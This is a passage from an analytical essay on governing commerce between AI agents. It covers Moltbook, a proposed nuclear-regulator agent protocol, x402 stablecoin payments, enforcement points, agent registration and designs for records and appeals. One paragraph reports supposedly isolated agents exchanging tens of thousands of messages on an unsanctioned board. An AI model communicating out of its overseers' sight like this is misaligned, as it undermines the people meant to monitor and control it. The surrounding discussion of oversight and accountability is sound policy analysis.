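The most active 1% of agents, fewer than 500, also produced 76% of all posts and comments. Earlier research found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments. If the most active 1% agreed on a rule, that would be weak evidence that the other 99% accepted it.

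To find out why agents wrote what they did, Dube and colleagues examined OpenClaw, the software that runs most of them. Before an agent writes anything, OpenClaw gives the model a text containing a file that describes the agent's identity, instructions on how to behave, stored notes and recent material from the site. The researchers concluded that this text largely determines what the agent writes. Agents may seem to learn from one another when they are only reacting to the text they were given, and they have no lasting memory of their social dealings. Fear was the most common emotion in the posts and comments that expressed one, which the researchers attribute to models having learned their language from people.

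So the identity files that owners supply, and developers' choices about what else agents read, explain much of what agents write on Moltbook. Examining the software can't show how much each of these contributes, or how much other agents do. That would require running the same agents with different files and comparing what they write. The study is still a good reason not to treat a lively discussion of governance on Moltbook as the start of a legislature.

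Agents can also communicate through channels nobody planned. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July.

### A nuclear regulator's questions

A public authority could also bring agents into its own procedures. Dave and colleagues, from two US national laboratories, propose this for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors. When the commission's staff need to know more about a design, they send the applicant a formal request for additional information. Each round typically takes 60 to 90 days, and the review of one NuScale design involved more than 4,000 questions.

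Under the proposed protocol, the regulator's agent would first question the applicant's agent informally. If the answer was good enough, the matter would end there without anyone's signature. If it wasn't, the regulator's agent would draft a formal request for a member of staff to approve. An official would also have to sign the final safety report, and someone at the company its application. The regulator's staff could watch every exchange as it happened and step in at any point.

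Dave and colleagues tried this on a mock review of software that detects faults in a reactor's cooling equipment. In one case, the agents dealt with two rounds of questions in under two minutes. In another, the applicant's agent admitted that some test reports had not been independently checked, and the regulator's agent drafted a formal request. The researchers report no use by the commission and write that adoption would need new regulations, guidance for staff and steady political support.

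They estimate that the protocol would cut the cost of a large review from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, and the time from 42 months to 15. These figures come from a model in which the researchers chose how much human work agents could replace. The table shows the work that would remain for people in their middle scenario, counting staff at both the regulator and the applicant.

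| Kind of question | Share of questions | Hours of human work now | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as a request for one design figure | 12% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Standard analysis | 24% | 12 | 1.8 |
| Complex engineering | 57% | 120 | 34 |
| New methods | 7% | 240 | 108 |

People would still do a lot of the work on the hardest questions. But about 80% of the projected savings come from complex engineering, where agents would take over 72% of the work, and hardly any come from the routine questions in the researchers' first example. As evidence for its optimistic view, the paper reports that 95% of the 1,236 documents analysed had no "blocking issue", such as a wait for data from a supplier. But a document with no outside delays can still need an expert's judgment, so this finding doesn't show that agents could handle most of the questions.

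The commission would keep its legal powers, its officials would sign every binding decision, and judges could examine a fuller record than they have today. This would automate work inside an institution rather than hand it to a parallel one. Premise 4 is still a concern, because the regulator's agent would decide which answers were good enough. Staff could read every exchange, but with thousands of questions they would probably concentrate on those the agent passed to them, and so see a selected set of cases, like the judges in the tribunal example. If the agent accepted a weak answer about a valve, there would be no formal request, and perhaps nobody would look at the valve again.

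The protocol would also set rules of procedure. Agents would have to register as acting for either the applicant or the regulator, so people living near the planned reactor could not use the channel. None of the seven main message types lets the applicant's agent ask the regulator's agent a question. Residents could still ask for a hearing under existing law, but if agents had already answered most of the questions informally, it might come too late to influence the design much.

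### When private rules reach people who never agreed

Unlike a standards body, a legislature can tax people, punish them and override their contracts without their consent. The x402 Foundation, for example, can't fine an importer that pays by bank transfer. In principle, then, rules among agents bind only those who choose to use the channel.

In practice, these rules can also affect people who did not freely choose them. The importer may have no real choice if every good supplier of port data sells only through x402. A convention may also hurt people outside the channel. If agents routinely ignored any supplier without a long record, a new company would lose sales under a rule it had no part in making and might not know about.

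Private rules affect the most people when a government adopts them. Many US states and cities give legal force to the National Electrical Code, a standard written by a private association. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipe failed by 394 votes to 390. Builders and homeowners in those places were then bound by the result, although few of them could have known about the vote. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against one of the steel companies in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*.

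Companies have long written technical standards, including most of those behind the web and card payments, which is a good objection to seeing agent protocols as a new threat to legislatures. W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* lists 126 participants from 29 organisations, including PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Google. Parliaments have no time to choose message formats and would probably choose badly. Most people are happy to leave this work to engineers. W3C also has a formal procedure for objecting to a decision.

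The objection is convincing for message formats, but less so for a default that decides who pays when the data are missing. Agents may also make such defaults harder to notice. An online shopper can see that a website offers no refunds and go elsewhere. If her agent accepts the same term thousands of times a day, she may learn of it only after losing money, and a legislator who hears no complaints has little reason to act.

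The test from the tribunal example also works for legislatures: do private rules change when the law does? In card payments, they did. Since 2019, European rules have required banks to check a customer's identity in two independent ways for most online payments, and the card networks revised 3-D Secure, a shared standard written by companies, to carry those checks.

A law requiring refunds for missing data would probably affect x402 in the same way, at least where Visa, Stripe or Coinbase handled the payment. These companies have licences they could lose and offices a regulator can visit. An anonymous developer running a copy of the code has neither, and could leave the old default in place for anyone who wanted it.

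## What existing law and payment intermediaries can reach

A law that requires refunds for missing data works only if an authority can enforce it against someone. Software can't be fined or called to a hearing, so the authority has to find a person or company involved in the payment. That could be the principal, the business that develops or operates the agent, the facilitator or card network that carries the payment, the issuer of the stablecoin, or whoever exchanges the tokens for goods or bank deposits. Premise 5, that people can't easily bring dealings back, is most plausible where the authority can reach none of them.

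### The principal

The principal is usually the easiest party to reach. A court can order a fruit importer to switch off its agent or pay damages, and a tax office can demand the importer's records. Neither needs to know how the agent works. These powers fail when nobody can identify the principal, or when it is in a country that won't cooperate.

Principals also need protection when their agents overspend. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what a consumer loses when someone else takes money from her account without permission, often to $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days. The Act covers transfers by "a person other than the consumer", but generally not by anyone to whom she gave her card or password. Suppose a shopper tells her agent to spend up to $100 and it spends $900. Her bank could argue that she made the payment herself, using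 software, or that she gave the agent access to her account. She could reply that she authorised only $100. The Act does not clearly resolve this dispute, and it doesn't protect the importer at all, because it covers only accounts held for personal or household purposes.

British law has a similar gap. Banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but Payment Expert (2026) reports that the rule requiring a customer's explicit consent leaves unclear who is responsible when an agent starts the payment. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says UK and EU payment companies must apply strong customer authentication, a two-part identity check, when a user starts an electronic payment. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, considers that check poorly suited to an agent making many payments on a consumer's behalf.

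In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which opened in July, the UK government asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents. It has already decided to replace the detailed authentication regulations with rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that focus on results. Much of the consultation is about helping Britain lead the market in agent payments. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the Treasury's plan for AI in finance also treats uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a barrier to adoption. This gives ministers a reason to decide who bears a loss, but not necessarily to decide in the customer's favour.

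Consumers who pay with stablecoins have even less protection. The consultation acknowledges that UK payment rules don't yet cover stablecoin payments. The government plans to include coins issued in Britain and may later add those from countries whose rules it recognises. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, declined in October 2026 to say which consumer laws apply to stablecoin issuers, according to Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026). Commenters had asked about laws including the 1978 Act.

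### Developers and operators

The company behind an agent is an attractive target for regulation because it can change the behaviour of thousands of copies at once. The EU's AI Act gives authorities some power over such companies, but it regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for and has no rules for deals between two agents. Its duty to disclose that a system is AI protects people who interact with the system directly, so it doesn't apply between two agents. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and judging an individual's creditworthiness, but not buying port data or vetting a company.

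The list does include AI that helps judges research facts and apply the law, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. The marketplace agent that refunded the importer $90 might fall into this category if its decisions had legal effects for the parties. Its operator would then need to keep logs and let people oversee the system from December 2027. An escrow that only runs fixed tests probably isn't an AI system under the Act, so an operator could avoid these duties by using a simpler program.

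Competition law is more specific about software that sets prices. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords align rents by pooling their private data. Under the department's proposed settlement of November 2025, the software could no longer use rivals' private data to recommend current rents, and RealPage could train it on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into following its prices. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates among them.

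These rules could apply to a marketplace that supplied one pricing agent to rival sellers. They would be harder to apply to separate agents that keep prices high without any agreement, as in the pricing experiments. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The customers who sued hadn't shown that the hotels agreed with one another to use it or shared confidential data through it.

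Singapore has relied on guidance. Its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions and requiring a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. In November 2025 the country's financial regulator also proposed AI risk guidelines, which cover agents, for banks and other financial companies.

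The new EU payment rules, on which negotiators have reached a provisional agreement, may make some companies liable if they fail to support strong customer authentication. According to the legal blog The Fine Print (2026), this would apply to companies that support payments without holding the money, and they would be liable up to the value of each affected payment. These companies could include the makers of some payment agents. When a person downloads an open model and runs an agent at home, there is no such company to hold liable.

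### Facilitators and card networks

A card payment passes through companies that regulators already supervise. The customer's bank can decline it, the network can expel a merchant, and the merchant's bank can hold back the takings. UK payment companies may delay some payments for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect fraud and need to contact the customer. They must also generally give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, and explain why.

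Facilitators are harder to classify. The main US law on stablecoins, the *GENIUS Act* (2025), includes in its definition of a "digital asset service provider" businesses that transfer digital assets to a third party for profit, but excludes those that validate transactions or operate a ledger. A facilitator submits a payment that someone else has signed, never holds the money and may charge a fee, so a lawyer could argue that it is or isn't a service provider. Even if it is, the main restrictions on service providers concern offering or selling coins, and relaying a customer's payment may be neither.

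EU law seems more likely to cover facilitators. Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), providers need authorisation to move tokens between addresses on a client's behalf. The European Banking Authority also advised in June 2025 that companies moving stablecoins for clients would generally need a payment licence after a transition period ending in March 2026.

A few companies, called facilitators, relay most x402 payments, so a legal order to one of them could interrupt a lot of traffic. But it wouldn't stop a determined buyer, because once the buyer has signed the payment authorisation, another facilitator or the seller can submit it to the blockchain for a fraction of a cent.

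### The stablecoin issuer

An issuer, unlike a facilitator, can make tokens unusable wherever they are. USDC, the dollar stablecoin that most x402 payments use, runs on a smart contract with a blacklist. When its issuer, Circle, adds an address to the list, the contract rejects every transfer to or from that address, whoever submits it.

Under the *GENIUS Act*, an approved issuer may issue coins only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order" to seize, freeze or destroy them or block their transfer, and does comply. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency and identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity". It must also be open to review or appeal, so whoever loses access to the money can contest the decision.

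The order must also arise under federal law, so an importer that wins an ordinary contract claim in state court doesn't seem to have a "lawful order" under the Act. The importer could still use the state's usual debt-collection methods, but the issuer's duty to freeze mainly helps governments rather than buyers whose suppliers won't pay a refund.

An issuer can freeze an address without knowing who owns it. In June 2026, US agencies proposed requiring issuers to identify only their direct customers, and provisionally rejected checks on every coin holder as unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). The importer and its supplier probably buy and sell USDC through an exchange, so Circle might never learn their names. A separate proposal from April would still require issuers to block unlawful transfers between people who aren't their customers (Morrison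 Foerster, 2026, *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*).

Most of this isn't yet in force. The Act and the OCC's rules for the issuers it supervises take effect on 18 January 2027. Service providers have until 18 July 2028 to stop dealing in coins from unapproved issuers, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that much of the other agencies' work was still at the proposal stage in November, including the rules on money laundering and sanctions. The Treasury wants those rules to start 12 months after it finalises them, so they are unlikely to apply before late 2027. Issuers already freeze tokens, however. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, says it has frozen billions of dollars' worth.

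The Act reaches foreign issuers through service providers, which can't offer a foreign coin in the United States unless its issuer is able and willing to obey lawful orders. The Act's limits on issuing and selling don't apply to people who keep coins in their own wallets or to two individuals who pay each other directly. But that exemption doesn't stop an issuer from freezing their coins.

Under MiCA, only a bank or a licensed electronic-money company can issue a stablecoin tied to a single currency, and the holder can demand its face value at any time. MiCA has no equally direct rule that an issuer must be able to freeze tokens, so European authorities rely mostly on sanctions law and criminal procedure. It does require the issuer of a dollar coin to stop issuing it in the EU if people in one currency area, such as the eurozone, use it for more than a million payments a day with a total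 value of over €200 million, averaged over a quarter. Agents paying two cents at a time could easily make a million payments a day, but these would total only about $20,000. They would have to make more than ten billion a day to reach the limit on value, so they could come to do most of their small dealings in dollar coins without triggering the rule.

### Where tokens become goods or bank money

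A supplier that earns USDC still has to pay its staff and landlord. To turn the tokens into bank money, it normally uses an exchange, which has to verify its customers' identities, report suspicious activity and obey court orders. If the supplier ships fruit instead of data, customs officers and food inspectors can examine the goods regardless of how the buyer paid.

Lawmakers designed many of these controls for large payments, so they work less well for small ones. US businesses that transmit money must pass on the names of the sender and recipient for transfers of $3,000 or more. The importer makes 500 payments a day totaling $10, so each is far below that threshold, and even their total would take 300 days to reach it. The EU's rule covers transfers of any size that a crypto company handles, but not tokens that two parties transfer directly.

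Tokens that never leave the agent economy don't pass through this checkpoint. If the supplier's agent could spend its income on computing and data from other agents, it would have little need for an exchange. Such spending doesn't seem common yet, judging by how few recipients of x402 payments passed the money on to other sellers.

### Stopping one payment stream

Suppose that in 2027 the importer's agent is paying the importer's data supplier two cents about every three minutes. A US court finds that a sanctioned company secretly owns the supplier and orders the payments to stop. How effective the order is depends on how the agents pay.

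| | Card | USDC through Coinbase | Token with no issuer, such as ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the next payment | The importer's bank, the card network or the supplier's bank | Coinbase, by refusing to relay it; Circle, by freezing an address | A facilitator, if the agents use one |
| How the payments might resume | The supplier finds another bank to accept cards for it | The supplier's server quotes a new address | The agents submit the payments themselves |
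| Money already paid | The supplier's bank can hold what it hasn't paid out | Circle can freeze whatever is still at a known address | Out of reach until it arrives at an exchange |
| Who hears an objection | The bank, then a court | The court that made the order | The court, if the order names a company |

Card payments are the easiest to stop, and a supplier that is cut off would struggle to start accepting them again because banks check new merchants and share lists of those they have expelled.

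Stablecoins held at a known address are easy to freeze, but the supplier can easily switch to a new address. An x402 seller states its address each time it asks for payment, so once the supplier notices the freeze, it can give a new one in its next reply. The importer's agent could be paying again within three minutes. The court would have to find each new address and identify it in an order, while the supplier could create a thousand of them for free. The freeze would still hurt the supplier if it had let its income build up at the frozen address.

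With ether, the court could turn to the companies that add transactions to the blockchain, but that approach has worked poorly. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides the source of cryptocurrency by mixing many users' deposits. At the peak a few months later, services that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses handled more than 70% of new Ethereum blocks. Other companies kept including those transactions, so the main effect on users was a slightly longer wait. A federal appeals court later ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction contracts that nobody can own or change, because they aren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

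In all three cases, the court would do best to order the importer to stop. The importer is a company with an office and a bank account, and it would risk a heavy penalty if it let its agent keep paying. Enforcement would be hard if both principals were unknown, the agents used a token with no issuer, and neither side needed to convert its income, but few businesses now trade that way.

### Registration and legal personality

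Freezing an address doesn't identify who should be held responsible for the payments. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) examines what institutions a market of agents would need, starting with identity. Companies have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and few people would risk a contract with an unregistered company. There is no comparable system for AI agents.

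Lawmakers could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. Someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can't foresee much of what it will do. If they are liable for all of it, they may decide not to use an agent, and if they aren't, people the agent harms may get no compensation.

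The alternative is to give the agent legal personality, so that it could own property and people could sue it in its own name. Companies are also artificial entities, and recognising them in law has made trade easier. A buyer with a claim wouldn't need to trace the person behind a wallet, and an agent that worked for thousands of principals, such as one that judges complaints, could be liable for its own mistakes.

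The weakness of giving agents legal personality is that they may not have enough money to pay damages. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent would need to control assets that a court could seize. Suppose a supplier gives its agent legal personality and $500, and the agent sells an importer false data that leads to a $20,000 loss. The importer wins in court but collects only $500, and the supplier starts another agent. Companies can also lack assets, but their directors have legal duties, and judges can sometimes make a company's owners pay. Lawmakers could require each agent to have $20,000 in insurance or deposits, which would protect the importer but keep out many small sellers.

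In the US, Utah and Idaho already prohibit legal personality for AI. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people could get much the same result as legal personality under existing law by setting up a company whose rules commit it to follow a program's decisions. For ordinary trade, registration seems better because it identifies somebody with assets and doesn't let a principal hide behind its own software. Legal personality would help most when no principal can be found, but such an agent has little reason to register or keep money where a court can take it.

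Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's record should last. A permanent blacklist discourages cheating, but it would punish an agent forever for one accidental breach. Long records can send all the business to a few established agents. If nobody protects the records, agents might erase or falsify them.

Regulators can test a finished car without seeing the factory, but to judge an advanced AI model they may need its training data and methods, which developers keep secret. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments might license agents for work such as law or finance, or allow them to deal only on approved platforms. Licensing would give governments a new way to control agents, but only those whose principals wanted to stay within the law.

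### Dollars outside the United States

Financial activity has moved beyond regulators' reach before, as it did with Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits in banks anywhere outside the United States, not just in Europe. In the 1950s, US rules capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. In 1955, Midland Bank in London offered 1⅞% on 30-day dollar deposits, when American banks could pay no more than 1%. The Soviet Union also kept dollars in European banks, partly because it feared that the US government might seize dollars held in New York.

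Reserve requirements gave foreign banks a further advantage. Suppose a US bank lends at 8% but has to leave a tenth of every deposit at the central bank, where the money earns nothing. On a deposit of $100, the bank earns $7.20, while a London bank with no such requirement earns $8. The London bank can offer the depositor up to 80 cents more and still do as well as the US bank. The Bank of England tolerated the business because it didn't involve British currency.

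In 1969 the economist Milton Friedman cited an estimate of $30 billion for the Eurodollar market. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements put the dollar debts of banks from outside the United States at about $12.8 trillion in mid-2018. The later measure is broader because it includes money those banks borrowed through their American branches, but the market became enormous on any measure.

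US regulators never brought the deposits back. Around 1980 they tried to persuade other countries to impose reserve requirements on Eurodollars, but failed to get an agreement. The United States then relaxed its own rules, letting banks run lightly regulated offices for foreign business from 1981 and removing most of the interest caps by 1986. This supports premise 5, because the institution that lost the business adapted to the market where it had gone.

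But regulators did gain control of dollar clearing. When a customer of one London bank pays dollars to a customer of another, the two banks normally settle through accounts at banks in New York. The US government can order the New York banks to refuse these payments, or punish a foreign bank that misuses the accounts. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and paid almost $9 billion. New York's regulator also suspended some of its dollar clearing for a year, which may have frightened other banks more than the fine did.

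This power has limits. If both customers use the same London bank, the bank can change two entries in its own books, and nothing has to pass through New York. Other countries' courts may also disagree. After President Reagan froze Libyan assets in 1986, a Libyan bank asked the London branch of Bankers Trust, an American bank, for the $131 million it held there. An English judge ruled in 1987 that English law governed the account and that Bankers Trust had to pay.

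A stablecoin issuer is in much the same position as the New York banks. Agents anywhere can pay one another in USDC, but each payment depends on a contract that one American company can change. A marketplace could escape as the London bank did, by keeping its members' balances in its own books and moving tokens only once a month. The issuer would then see only the monthly totals.

The Eurodollar market therefore partly supports premise 5. Governments lost the power to set the terms of deposits but kept, and later used, the power to block particular payments. If agent markets develop in the same way, authorities may be able to block payments to a sanctioned supplier long after they have lost any say over how old port data must be for the buyer to get a refund.

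### When pressure moves dealings out of sight

Critics argue that these controls mostly catch people who have no need to hide. They say that if authorities freeze one issuer's tokens, agents will switch to another issuer's or to a token that nobody can freeze, and their dealings will be harder to follow.

Recent events give them some support. In March 2025 American and European authorities seized the website of Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange under sanctions, and Tether froze about $28 million there. The operators soon moved customers to a new exchange called Grinex, partly using a stablecoin tied to the rouble and issued by a company in Kyrgyzstan. That company was unlikely to obey an American freezing order.

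Pressure on payment companies can also cut off a customer without a court order, which gives honest people a reason to leave the conventional payment system. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had ordered them to stop. WikiLeaks began taking bitcoin the next year. The decision could be contested, but it took a long time before an Icelandic court ordered a local payment company to resume processing card donations to WikiLeaks.

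Yet the same cases show how much is lost by leaving. WikiLeaks said the card companies' action had cut off 95% of its income. Tornado Cash kept running under sanctions, but its use fell sharply. Even criminals often use tokens that an issuer can freeze. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that stablecoins made up 63% of the value of illicit transactions in 2024. Criminals seem to accept the risk because these coins hold their value and are easy to spend or exchange. A supplier that charges two cents has a similar reason to avoid ether, whose price can fall by a tenth in a day.

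Most businesses would therefore probably stay with the visible intermediaries, and those that left would include a large share of those authorities most want to watch. Whether a rule drives out other businesses depends on how burdensome it is. An importer won't give up USDC just because Circle can freeze a sanctioned company's wallet, but it might if it had to prove its identity for every two-cent payment.

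The evidence from these cases may apply less to agents, because people stay with a familiar currency or payment company largely to avoid the trouble of switching. An agent can read a seller's new terms, swap one token for another and pay in a few seconds. If principals let their agents choose the cheapest method each time, a small increase in the cost of supervised payments could move a lot of business to unsupervised ones before a regulator noticed. A principal can prevent this by listing the tokens and facilitators its agent may use, and an authority can require the companies it supervises to keep such a list.

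## Proposals for keeping agent dealings open to inspection and appeal

To award damages, a court needs to know who should pay and have records to judge the case by. Agents that trade through their own channels may not provide this information, so researchers, companies and public agencies have proposed ways to identify the parties and keep records from the start. Other proposals would make agents' agreements easier to understand or give people time to object. If these designs worked well, premise 3 would fail, because dealings could move to agent channels without becoming less legible.

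Who can impose such a design depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Inside one organisation, a single owner governs every agent and can apply any control it likes. In a shared marketplace, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none controls the whole. On the open internet, agents deal with strangers under no central authority. A marketplace operator could require everyone who joins to keep logs, but no operator can set conditions for two agents that find each other through public Agent Cards and pay in stablecoins.

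### Tying an agent to somebody responsible

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare agents to drivers. Training makes drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates. The paper lists equivalents for agents, many of which were only proposals when it was published.

Identity binding is the equivalent of a number plate. Somebody checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. If the seller that copied its 2021 port records to fill in 2022 had registered in this way, the fruit importer would have known only that a real company was behind the wallet when it paid its $5,000. Three months later, it could have asked the intermediary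 whom to sue. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to make such a request, and on what grounds.

They also propose an identifier for each running copy of an agent, since copies of the same model have different users, tools and histories. If an agent created several sub-agents and divided a harmful task among them, the identifier could link their actions to the original agent. Existing login credentials usually work for only one service and don't cover dealings between agents.

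An identifier could also carry certificates, for example about how closely people oversee the agent. But certifiers need supervision too. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Several groups have started to build identity systems for agents. Data Transfer Initiative's *What–or whom–do you trust?* (2026) lists AAuth, a protocol that lets an agent's provider publish a cryptographic identity for each running copy, and the nonprofit Aria.bar's registry, which is based on internet domain names. Many entries in ERC-8004 are empty, so registration doesn't guarantee that anyone is answerable for an agent.

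The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing identity standards to recognise agents, limit what they may do and keep records of their actions. This early work on standards didn't oblige anyone to identify an agent.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent through its vendor without universal registration. The method uses a "canary", which is distinctive content placed where the agent will read it. The vendor can then search its records for the canary and find the customer whose agent read it. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. Canaries based on meaning instead of exact wording still worked when agents paraphrased or filtered what they read. But the method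 needs a vendor with records to search, so it wouldn't find someone who runs an open model on a computer at home.

A seller with a known identity can still delete or alter its messages. Each agent could send an outside record-keeper a short code calculated from every message, which would reveal any later change. The record-keeper would never see the message, and the agents would be delayed by only a fraction of a second. However, the code would be useless if both sides had deleted the message. For a regulator to read the exchange, the record-keeper would have to hold a full copy, probably encrypted, and there would have to be a rule about who could open it.

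### Turning a conversation into a commitment

Even a complete log may not show what two agents agreed to. Suppose a buyer's agent asks for a legal check on an offer, the seller then revises the offer, and the buyer accepts. The log records the check and the acceptance, but not whether the check covered the final terms.

Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), both researchers at IBM, study a possible remedy in *From Conversations to Commitments*. Their system, Talea, stores agents' messages as signed records and uses A2A to carry out tasks. The records use the AT Protocol, created for social networks such as Bluesky. Each reply includes a code identifying the exact version of the message it answers, so an acceptance can't be mistaken for agreement to a later offer.

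Their main example is an airline that needs hotel rooms after a disrupted flight. One hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 dirhams each, the airline proposes 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600. The deal then goes through these steps:

1. The airline's gateway, a program that controls what its agents may sign, checks that the agent has permission to accept and that the budget can cover 72,000 dirhams.
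2. The gateway reserves the 72,000 dirhams and records an acceptance of the final offer.
3. The hotel's gateway checks the acceptance and its own stock of rooms. It either allocates 120 rooms and confirms, or closes the offer.
4. The airline counts the money as committed if the hotel confirms, and releases it if the hotel closes the offer.

If the airline hears nothing by the deadline, it has to keep the money in reserve, because the hotel may have confirmed in a message that hasn't arrived. This protects the hotel, but a lost message could tie up the airline's money indefinitely.

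Eberhardt and Habiba built only part of this. A test system run by a single operator can publish messages, pass tasks between agents and recover earlier conversations. In one exercise, an agent restarted and used the recovered record to answer a follow-up question. The gateways, the reservations and the controls on confidential information exist only as specifications.

The researchers evaluated the design by working through the hypothetical booking and running checks on a simplified model. The model never overspent the budget or lost track of a confirmed booking while all the rules were in force, but it did when they removed some. These checks don't show that shared records work better than ordinary signed messages, and the researchers don't claim they do.

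Talea helps less when the airline needs 300 rooms from three competing hotels. No hotel can be allowed to see the others' offers or learn how many rooms the airline still needs, since a hotel that knew the airline was 80 rooms short late in the evening could raise its price. Each hotel can therefore read only its own exchange with the airline, and it could have kept a record of that without Talea. Only the airline can see all three deals and explain why each hotel got its share. A hotel that lost the business would know no more about the reason than the supplier whose card an agent passed over in the importer's marketplace.

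Even a careful system leaks some information during bargaining. If the airline proposes 560 dirhams because another hotel has offered 580, the proposal is a clue to the rival's price. Eberhardt and Habiba mention that a sealed-bid tender with rules announced in advance could avoid this. The importer's staff bought data in much the same way before they had an agent.

The study doesn't settle whether shared records help people inside one organisation, such as an auditor who arrives after the deal. The researchers specify an experiment to test this by comparing shared records with signed messages that have equally good records. They didn't examine companies that cooperate on a deal and are willing to share its record.

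### The same format with two meanings

Eberhardt and Habiba also warn that two parties can hold identical records and interpret them differently. Suppose the importer's agent asks for port data with a maximum age of 3,600 seconds, and the supplier's agent accepts. The importer counts from when somebody observed the ships, but the supplier counts from when its server created the file. A file created ten minutes ago from yesterday's observations therefore meets the supplier's limit but not the importer's. Every field is valid and both signatures are genuine, so software that checks the format will find nothing wrong.

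*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes three settings that help explain why agreeing on definitions is harder between organisations. A single company can give all its agents one definition. Members of a marketplace can agree on a definition in its rules, though each may have reasons to prefer its own. Strangers on the open internet may discover only during a dispute that their definitions differ. Agreeing on definitions takes time once, before trading starts, and adds very little time to each purchase afterwards.

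### Time to object

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agent infrastructure as less mature in detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* similarly argues that a payment system is incomplete if nobody can resolve problems when services fall short. The association has an interest in that conclusion because it sells dispute resolution, but the flawed port records show that there is a real need for it.

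| Design | Where it exists now | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute clause | Ordinary contracts and marketplace terms | Almost nothing until somebody complains |
| A person's decision on appeal | Some marketplaces, and some automated decisions about people under EU law | Hours or days for each appeal |
| Reversible payment | Card payments; x402 needs a separate escrow or a willing seller | The seller waits before the money is safely its own |
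| Delay above a set value | Bank holds on some suspicious payments | A day or more on each large payment |

A dispute clause specifies who will decide a dispute, which rules apply and the deadline for complaints. It costs little, but it helps only a buyer who notices a fault before the deadline.

A right to a human decision needn't slow down every case. If the agent marketplaces in the tribunal example resolved 950 disputes a year, one loser in ten appealed and each appeal took an hour, the appeals would take a reviewer 95 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it wouldn't help the importer, which is a company.

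Reversible payments make the seller wait until the money is secure. The importer spends $10 a day on port data. If it could reclaim each payment up to 30 days after making it, about $300 of the supplier's income would always be at risk. Borrowing that sum at 10% would cost the supplier $30 a year, less than 1% of its $3,650 in annual sales to the importer. A new supplier would find the first month harder, and any supplier could lose money to buyers who read the data and then demanded a refund.

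A delay could apply only to payments above $1,000, so the importer's two-cent requests wouldn't be held up. If the importer's agent tried to spend $50,000 by mistake, a one-day delay would give staff a chance to stop the payment. The same delay wouldn't have exposed the copied records, which took three months to find.

Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which would void or undo an agent's actions, and note that a company can benefit from them even if few others adopt them. But undoing a change to the company's own database is much easier than recovering money from a stranger. Legal Context Protocol, a white paper, argues that the payment method largely determines whether a buyer has any recourse. A pure cryptocurrency wallet does leave the buyer in a much weaker position, but the paper's claim that it offers no recourse is too strong, since investigators can sometimes trace a wallet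 through an exchange.

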